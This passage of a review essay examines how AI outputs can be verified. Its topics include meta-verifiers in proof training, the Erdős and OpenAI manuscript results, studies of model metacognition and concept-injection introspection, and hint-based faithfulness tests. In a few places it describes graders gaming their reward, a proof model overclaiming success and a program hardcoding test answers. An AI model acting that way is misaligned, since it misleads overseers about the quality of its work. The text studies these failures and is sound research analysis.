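$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

A grader could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score of 0 while describing flaws that the proof doesn't contain. It would then be right for the wrong reason, like a model that guesses a dose. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' assessments of the first grader's reports, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's quality score for each report. The average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and the final measurement,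 some of the improvement may come from the first grader learning to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly.

The model that writes proofs had a problem of its own. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

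$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ depends on how closely the model's own score matches the grader's and on whether the flaws it reports are real. The highest possible rewards are as follows.

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
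| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the model always earns a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, but it earns the most for a good proof. It therefore has an incentive to look for flaws and repair them before it finishes.

The meta-verifier protects against invented flaws but much less against missed ones, since a report of no flaws gives it nothing to confirm. At first, the experts' scores guarded against missed flaws. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced those scores with an automatic procedure that graded each proof many times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no report contained a confirmed flaw, the proof got a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

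Repeated grading works well against flaws the grader sometimes notices. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. But if the grader never notices a certain kind of flaw, 64 readings are no better than one. Training could make such flaws more common, because a proof with one would earn full marks and the model would learn to write more like it.

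The best evidence that this did not happen on a large scale comes from experts outside the loop, who assessed the final proofs from three contests. The model had revised its attempts until one passed all 64 readings or it ran out of rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest whose top human score that year was 90. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof, but they don't give a figure. This is a large change from the olympiad attempts that almost always ended in a claim of success.

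Other people can also check a list of specific flaws. A reader who might never have found the gap in a proof can often confirm it once someone points to the line, so the list is more useful to them than a stated confidence of 20%.

### Seven hundred open problems

Contest problems have known solutions and statements that their setters have checked for clarity, but open problems may have neither. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran a research system called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia includes a component that checks proofs written in prose. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of each stage.

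| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed the system's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| New solution to all or part of a problem | 4 |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were flawed even though they had passed the system's check. But the check may have been better than this suggests, because nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected. If none of those was correct, there were about 625 bad answers, excluding the 12 that people could not classify, and the check passed only 137 of them, or 22%. In that case, most of the answers that passed were bad because so few of the 700 were good. A check that works well on contest problems can therefore pass mostly flawed answers when a system attempts very hard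 ones.

Human checking had limits too. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. The answer justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four thought the theorems were standard enough to accept, but one thought the step was not rigorous. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team used a different version of the answer in the paper. A Lean proof would have settled whether the step followed.

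Lean would not have helped with the 50 technically correct answers that solved the wrong problem, because its kernel could have accepted a formal proof of any of the problem statements as written. Some problems had lost a condition when someone copied them, and others used terms with more than one accepted meaning. The database reproduced Erdős's wording of problem 75 accurately, but that wording did not express what he had intended. Feng and colleagues add that so little of the research literature exists in Lean that requiring formal proofs would prevent a system from using many known results it might need.

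Of the 13 answers to the intended problems, nine were for problems already solved in the literature. This makes those answers less novel but no less well supported, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it first.

In a smaller trial, described in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After feedback, it considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one submission that experts later judged wrong.

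### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof that a computer could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased model. These were checked less than the first ten results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems.

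Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits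 outside experts.

Independent checks have covered only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians' advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

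Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These failures hardly matter for a formalised result, because if the kernel accepts the proof and the statement is right, the theorem has full support even if the model failed on thousands of other problems. But when a result is unformalised and nobody has read it, the model's success rate is one of the few pieces of evidence a reader has. The 722 manuscripts include results of both kinds, so a reader has to know which kind each one is.

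Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An unreadable proof with a faithful formalisation still establishes its theorem, although nobody may learn from it why the theorem is true. Without a formalisation, others can't yet check a proof that experts can't follow.

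Lee also asked ChatGPT about the collection, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". On this view, that verdict carries little weight unless ChatGPT identifies a faulty step, and the confidence of the model that wrote the proof carries little weight either.

### Claims that no one can formalise

One objection is that most of what people ask AI systems has no proof. Lean can confirm that 15 × 20 = 300 and that 10 × 20 = 200, but mathematics can't determine which figure the formulary should have printed, because that depends on how the drug affects children. Discussing training in an interview with Scientific American, OpenAI researchers similarly said that earlier reasoning models did well on problems with one numerical answer, which are easy to check, whereas the answers people want in practice may be mostly right with some errors.

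Supporters of the view can reply that a check doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The answer of 300 mg rests on several claims, and the nurse can check most of them separately. She can look up whether the formulary lists 15 mg per kg, weigh the child, and do the multiplication. A pharmacist would have to judge whether the standard dose suits this child, who may have a kidney condition. The nurse has to reconstruct her steps herself if the system gives only a number, but she can check them in a minute if it also cites the page and shows the calculation.

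Tests play a similar part in programming. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate doses, and the program is wrong for 1% of patients. The program would pass all of 20 randomly chosen test cases about 82% of the time, since $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$. With 300 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Passing the larger test is good evidence that errors are rare among patients like those in the test, but it doesn't rule errors out, as a formal proof might. The tests must be independent of the program. If the model saw the test cases in advance, it could write a program that stores their answers and passes every test without calculating anything.

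Checking sources can be equally simple. Anyone can look up a reference, so the view would count a citation as checkable support, but people often don't check. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The papers' authors and reviewers evidently didn't look up those references.

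After finding a source, a checker still has to judge how far it supports the claim. That judgment is much harder to reduce to a routine that anyone can follow, and for most questions outside mathematics it is the larger part of the work.

When people can check only some of a system's answers, they also end up relying again on the system's own assessment, this time to decide which answers to check. The Erdős team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so they used the system's own check to select 212 to read. A nurse who can't look up every dose needs similar guidance on which ones to look up.

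## Does a model's confidence draw on knowledge of itself?

A nurse who can check only some of a model's answers should start with those it is least confident in, if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That confidence may depend on the model's own state, such as whether it has learned the dose of this drug. It may instead depend on features of the question, since questions about rare drugs and obscure prizes look hard and most models get them wrong more often.

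An experienced teacher can use her knowledge of exams to predict fairly well which questions a pupil she has never met will fail. If a model's confidence works this way, it is a judgement about a kind of question, and another model could make it equally well. To judge its own answer in a stronger sense, the model would need privileged access, information about its own state that an outsider could not get from the input alone.

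### What shared difficulty can explain

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. A's confidence depends only on how hard each question is for models in general.

| Who answers correctly | Questions | A's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 100% |
| Only A | 20 | 50% |
| Only B | 20 | 50% |
| Neither | 10 | 0% |

A's confidence looks excellent by the usual measures. It is perfectly calibrated, because A is right on all the questions marked 100%, half of those marked 50% and none of those marked 0%. It also separates right answers from wrong ones well. There are 2,100 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,700 of them (50 × 30 + 20 × 10) and equal confidence in 400 (20 × 20). Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,700 + 200) / 2,100, or about 0.90.

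But on the 40 questions where only one model is right, A's confidence is always 50%, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A's confidence also predicts B's results exactly as well as A's own. A nurse with access to both systems could use A's confidence to find the questions that need checking, but it would not help her choose between their answers when they disagreed.

A high score for self-assessment therefore doesn't show that a model knows anything about itself. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on, among other things, their "knowledge boundary". Each model outputs "yes" or "no" to whether it can solve a problem, and its score is the share of these answers that match its results. If A outputs "yes" for the 50 easy questions and "no" for the 10 hard ones, it matches on all 60. If it gives the same answer for all of the disputed 40, it matches on half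 of them, so it scores 80% without any self-knowledge. Researchers have to compare models with each other to rule out that a high score reflects only how hard the questions are for models in general.

### Twenty models and the questions that divide them

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, made that comparison with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model attempted a question, they asked whether it could answer and allowed only yes or no. For the general-knowledge set, SQuAD, they removed the passage that normally comes with each question and asked whether the model could answer without the passage.

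Two models can rank questions similarly by difficulty and still give different answers, because one answers yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden, continuous signal with a cut-off. It estimates how strongly two models' signals are correlated, whatever their cut-offs. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in these signals. The models seemed to rank the questions by much the same measure of difficulty and to differ mainly in their cut-offs. The structure was less clear on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, and the method's assumptions failed on some of them.

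The main test, pairwise calibration, measures whether differences in confidence between two models correlate with differences in their performance. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better on it. The measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

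Even these small values need not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose a weak model always says no and a strong one usually says yes. The more confident model will usually do better, though neither has assessed any particular question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation between confidence and performance disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

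They also shuffled the questions, pairing each model's confidence judgement and result on one question with the other model's judgement and result on a random question. On most benchmarks, this made pairwise calibration much higher than when both models were judged on the same question. The example of A and B shows why, because both are confident and right on an easy question, which leaves no difference to detect. After shuffling, A's easy question is often paired with one that B finds hard, and the more confident model is then usually the one that is right. The models' confidence did contain information about their results, but the two models shared most of that information.

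Next, Moran and Whiting predicted a model's results from the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models. They compared this with the model's own judgement, sampled 20 times to reduce noise. The average predicted better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model's own judgement. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging over models cancels their individual mistakes about difficulty. A model with some self-knowledge but a poor sense of difficulty could still predict its own results less accurately than the average does.

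#### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, differences in confidence were correlated with differences in performance even between equally accurate models. Almost all of this effect came from pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

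They were looking for the ability to assess one's capabilities without exercising them, so they don't count this. Trying a problem is still a good way for a system to find out whether it can solve it, and it gives the system information about itself that a difficulty rating would not. But it takes about as much computation as answering, so it would not help a hospital decide in advance which questions to send to which system. It also doesn't work for facts. A model can try a multiplication and detect that it has gone wrong, but trying to recall a birthday only produces a date, without showing whether the date is right.

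The relation between two reasoning models was not statistically significant, which Moran and Whiting say they would expect if both models were computing their answers. This is puzzling, because trying a problem should have given each model some information about its own chances of success. Perhaps the two models succeeded and failed on such similar problems that little difference remained to detect.

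#### What a yes or no can hide

Yes-or-no answers are easier to compare across different companies' models, but they discard degrees of confidence. Suppose only model A can answer a question, and A's confidence is 95% while model B's is 55%. Both might well say yes, and the test would record no difference. In the abstention study described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues found that corrected token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings in words. Graded measures may therefore reflect self-knowledge that a yes or no leaves out.

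Moran and Whiting found information that the models had not used in their judgements. They built a simple classifier from surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, including sentence length and words such as "maybe" and "stuck". On legal questions, the classifier predicted a Gemini Flash model's results with an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own judgement scored 0.47. The classifier may also have been picking up shared difficulty, but the gap shows that a yes-or-no judgement can lose much of the available information.

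The models also tended to fail on the same questions. On SQuAD, one scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in their performance, so there was little model-specific ability for confidence to reflect. The study gives good reason to doubt that a model's yes-or-no prediction, made before it attempts a question, reflects anything specific to that model. It is weaker evidence about token probabilities, or about models whose knowledge differs substantially.

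### What models learn when they learn to predict themselves

Ordinary training rarely rewards models for self-knowledge. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) therefore trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then examined what the models had learned.

Before answering, and without writing any reasoning, the models predicted the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Before training, their stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with that probability. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics left out of training. The trained predictions were clearly useful, though the comparison is a little unfair because the earlier confidence came from the model's text and the later predictions came from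 a probe attached to its internal activations.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a different quantity, which they call output consistency. For a question with $M$ options to which the model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, it is

$$1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i .$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is right. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

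In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some specialties and tested on others. Its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and it gave high predictions to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test was much closer to the training questions, since it consisted of easy multiplications and the model had been trained on harder multiplications and easy additions.

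How far a question is from the training data seems to explain the difference. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training questions and closer to consistency when it did not.

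Yax and colleagues interpret the two patterns as third-person and first-person knowledge. Third-person knowledge comes from past results. A model that has seen its results on many multiplications can predict how it will do on another, but so could an observer with the same records, and this knowledge doesn't extend to unfamiliar subjects. First-person knowledge comes from consistency, a property of the model's present state that the model can use on any question. The predictions still followed consistency when the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network, so the probe was not simply copying the final answer probabilities.

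This is some of the better evidence that confidence can draw on a model's own state. A comparison across models would strengthen it, because a question that makes one model waver probably makes others waver too. The models were also small, and the questions had fixed answer options.

If the first-person reading is right, there is also a limit to what a model can learn by looking inward. Yax and colleagues point out that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that nothing inside it may distinguish the two. Consistency doesn't show that an answer is justified either. A dosage system that always outputs 300 mg because the figure is common would be highly consistent, and its confidence would accurately reflect its state, but the answer would still have no support.

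### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews studies of several things besides confidence that a model might know about itself. It says a test of introspection should meet two conditions, privileged access and "second-order computation", meaning that the model's report comes from a state that represents something about another of its states, such as "I guessed this answer".

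Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to itself by training it to predict features of its own answers. According to Singh and colleagues, the model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model with equivalent information did. The other model could read the prompt just as well, so this result counts against the view that self-prediction relies only on signals available to both models.

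A model can predict its own answers without representing anything about itself. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a dosage question would have three digits. The model could work out 300 internally and then count the digits. Binder and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, which they call self-simulation. Self-simulation would meet the condition of privileged access, since an outsider can't run the model's computation by reading the prompt, but it would need only the ordinary computation about doses.

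Dillon Plunkett and colleagues studied something closer to a model's grounds for its outputs. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy, using randomly chosen weights for five features of each option. The training examples never stated the weights. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choice outside that training.

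Because the weights were random, the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge about what people want. It also made its choices and its reports in separate conversations, so it could not have inferred the weights by rereading its choices. It might still have stored a fact about its preferences during training and retrieved it when asked, as someone might know from habit that they always choose the cheapest flight. That would be real self-knowledge, but it would not involve observing a decision as it happened.

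Other tests fail to show privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to classify new sentences. The model succeeded, but it didn't need access to those states to do so. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match it using only the initial numerical codes for the input tokens, before the network had processed them. When they instead grouped sentences by an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, the model's accuracy dropped to about what it would get by always choosing the larger group. An arbitrary direction is a demanding test, though, and a model might still have access to states that matter more to its work.

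They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt claimed, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to sort the strength of its competing "beliefs" into three classes. Llama 3 70B was right about the strength of its learned belief 46% of the time. A classifier given only the codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

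### Injecting a concept

If researchers change a model's internal state directly, nothing in the input reveals the change, so the model can detect it only through privileged access. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a technique called concept injection.

1. Choose a concept, such as text in capital letters. Record the model's activations on a prompt that contains it and on a similar prompt that doesn't.
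2. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and that on some trials nothing will happen.
4. On the injection trials, add the vector to the activations in one layer of the network.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

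When the researchers injected the vector for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection at the start of their replies, before the concept could have appeared in their own text.

Lindsey set four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's report of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier words doesn't qualify. The report must also come from an internal recognition of the state, not merely from a tendency to output a word. For example, a network stimulated to produce "love" would reply "love" when asked what it is thinking about, without having recognised anything.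 Asking the model whether it notices an unusual thought is meant to rule this out, because "yes" is not the injected word. Lindsey accepts that this evidence for recognition is indirect, and calls the ability highly unreliable.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word. It seems to have consulted its earlier internal states to decide whether an output was its own. Judging its own grounds would require something closer to this than to noticing an injected thought. The experiment also shows that a false internal record can make a model claim an output that someone else wrote.

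#### Something unusual, or something inside?

Singh and colleagues object that, in the main experiment, "someone changed my activations" is true on exactly the same trials as "something here is unusual". They therefore added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but used a prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. A model that monitors its internal states for interference should be able to tell these trials from real injections.

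Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, so they used open ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern, rarely reporting an injection on normal trials and often reporting one on injection trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that someone had altered its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

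This undermines the claim that these models detect interference specifically. They may still detect something about themselves, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state. A person who feels dizzy has noticed something about their own body even if they can't tell whether the cause is a drug or a spinning chair. Singh and colleagues agree that recognising the source of a change is different from representing one's own state. They also say that passing their test would not have established second-order computation, because a model could follow a simple rule of reporting an injection whenever some internal value was unusually large.

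Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether two very large open models could identify which of 821 concepts had been injected into them. Detection depended heavily on the layer. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the correct concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses that named a concept, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept, but they generally did not.

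When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began its reply, the model still detected the change about as often but named the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses the concept, with the continuing injection sometimes pushing it towards the right word. They compare this with an influential theory that people only partly notice their mental processes and make up the rest.

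Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. Neither model reported an injection on trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true rate of false reports could be as high as about 10%. At one setting, which they chose for its clear effect, injections also led Qwen to report, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported an injected thought even more often, so a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the result.

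Other evidence suggests that a model's guesses can contain some information about an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's guesses carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept it was, and 1.05 bits after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make the right word more likely without the model recognising anything, which was Lindsey's worry about "love".

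#### Inside the mechanism

Researchers can observe everything that happens inside an open model, so they can look for the mechanism behind these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that make the model answer "No" by default. Many features in earlier layers each respond to certain kinds of injected change, and together they switch the gates off. When the researchers set the gates back to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the injected concept relied mostly on other parts of the network, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

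The ability came from later training. Before that training, the Gemma model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a family of models with public copies from each training stage, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability, so a model's denial that it can observe its own states is poor evidence that it can't. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, giving the model the document about introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

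Macar and colleagues make it hard to dismiss detection as a general push towards answering "yes". It is less clear whether the mechanism is second-order, because features that respond to irregular activations and switch off a default "No" are a more complicated version of the simple rule that Singh and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses such a signal. If the signal also made the model hedge or recheck its work, there would be more reason to treat it as information about the model's own processing.

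### Is a useful signal enough?

The mechanism may not need to be second-order to be useful in practice. A car's fuel gauge reports on the car's own state without anything like thought about itself, and drivers rightly rely on it. Lindsey claims only "functional" introspective awareness, and Singh and colleagues accept that functional success is possible without the stronger kind. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and argues that detecting an internally caused change is itself introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change internally and is not a direct translation of it into an answer.

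This reply seems right about the nurse's needs. If a signal inside the dosage system reliably rose when its answer was wrong, she would want to see it, whatever philosophers called it. But the signal has to bear on whether the dose is justified. Noticing that a researcher has injected the idea of bread is very different from noticing that a dose came from a common pattern in text rather than a formulary.

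A signal can also be useful without being private. If the nurse relied on Model A's shared sense of difficulty, she would check 50 questions and find all 30 mistakes. The signal would mislead her when the system's knowledge differed from what the question suggested. For example, the system might never have learned the dose of a common drug, or an update might have overwritten it. The question would still look easy, so the system's confidence would still be high.

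Some apparent evidence of self-knowledge can be explained without it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly rose when they added a relevant document to its input. This adjustment is useful, but anyone who could see the document could have made it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The clearest way to separate self-knowledge from shared difficulty is to change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could invent 200 drugs with similar names and train two copies of a model on texts that mention all of them equally often. Copy A's texts would give doses for only the first 100 drugs, and copy B's for only the other 100. Each copy would then rate its confidence for all 200 drugs on a graded scale, before answering and without writing any reasoning.

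Suppose each copy gets 90 of its own 100 doses right and none of the other copy's. If confidence depended on how hard the questions look, its AUROC would be about 0.5, because nothing in a question shows which copy was taught the answer. If confidence instead reflected which doses the copy had been taught, the AUROC would be about 0.95. A further test would be to swap the two copies' confidence scores. If each copy's confidence reflected what it had been taught, using B's confidence to predict whether A's answers are right would give an AUROC of about 0.05, whereas a signal shared by both copies would predict either copy's accuracy equally well.

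Mentioning every drug equally often prevents a copy from succeeding by recognising familiar names. In a related experiment, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts and found that training it on other questions improved its judgements about which of those facts it knew. Comparing two copies with different knowledge would show whether such judgements reflect what the particular model knows.

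The researchers could also teach each copy consistently false doses for another set of drugs. If confidence follows output consistency, it would be high for these drugs too. High confidence in the false doses would show that the copies could tell whether they had learned a dose, but not whether it was right.

A positive result would establish privileged access of a kind that matters to users, but a simple internal cue could still produce that result. To test for second-order computation, researchers would have to find the signal behind the confidence and vary it independently of its usual trigger. If familiarity with a dose raised confidence, they could artificially raise the familiarity signal for a drug whose dose the copy had never learned. If confidence also rose, it would be tracking that signal rather than the copy's knowledge of the dose.

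## Are the reasons a model gives the reasons for its answer?

Even if a model can detect that it has learned a dose, a nurse may want to know why it recommends that dose for this child. Suppose the dosage system outputs 300 mg and explains that the formulary lists 15 mg per kg and the child weighs 20 kg. Both statements are true, and together they support the answer. But the system might have produced 300 mg because the figure is common in text about doses, and then generated an explanation to fit that answer.

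In that case the answer would have propositional justification but not doxastic justification, and the explanation would be a poor guide to what the system will do next. If another drug has an unusual dose, a system that works from the page will probably get it right, while one that repeats common figures will probably get it wrong and may explain its mistake just as fluently.

### The argument that models lack basing

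Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models systematically lack basing, a term he applies to actions. A system has basing if its actions follow from the explanations it gives for them. His evidence comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.5, which worked on two optimisation tasks. In each round, the model saw measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

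One task was to make small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code for the processor. The measurements in that task give little information about what happens inside the processor. The other task was to improve the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes, and it included direct measurements of how training was going.

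| Task | The change improved the result | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a classifier | 60% | 90% |

The two tasks show that a model can be wrong about why a change works, and can also diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. With one program, the model expected its changes to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely moved from 22.2%, so the model's explanation was wrong. With the classifier, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made learning unstable, but when it limited the size of the updates to fix this, the measure of error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

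Chacón Sartori concludes that the explanations did not cause the actions in either case. But people can act on mistaken reasons. In the misprint case, the answer of 200 mg rests on the formulary page even though the page is wrong. Similarly, the model may have chosen its compiler instruction because it expected fewer cache misses. A treatment can also fail even though the doctor chose it because of a correct diagnosis. Limiting the size of updates is a standard response to unstable training, so the action in that example seems to follow from the diagnosis.

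If both columns of the table cover the same rounds, the explanation was correct and the action succeeded in at least 50% of the classifier rounds (60 + 90 − 100) and at least 13% of the program rounds. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can show only that the reported failures are possible, not how common they are. That is a much weaker claim than saying that models' outputs systematically lack basing.

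A further experiment comes closer to testing whether the model used its evidence. The average success rate on the programs fell from 33.3% when the model could see five earlier rounds to 20.0% when it could see ten. Chacón Sartori argues that the model would have improved if its outputs had rested on accumulated evidence. But the results were erratic, with one program falling from 50% to 0% and another rising from 0% to 40%. A model can also use evidence badly without ignoring it. A more direct test would be to change the reported rate of cache misses and see whether the model still chose the same instruction.

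### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, by changing the model's input. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

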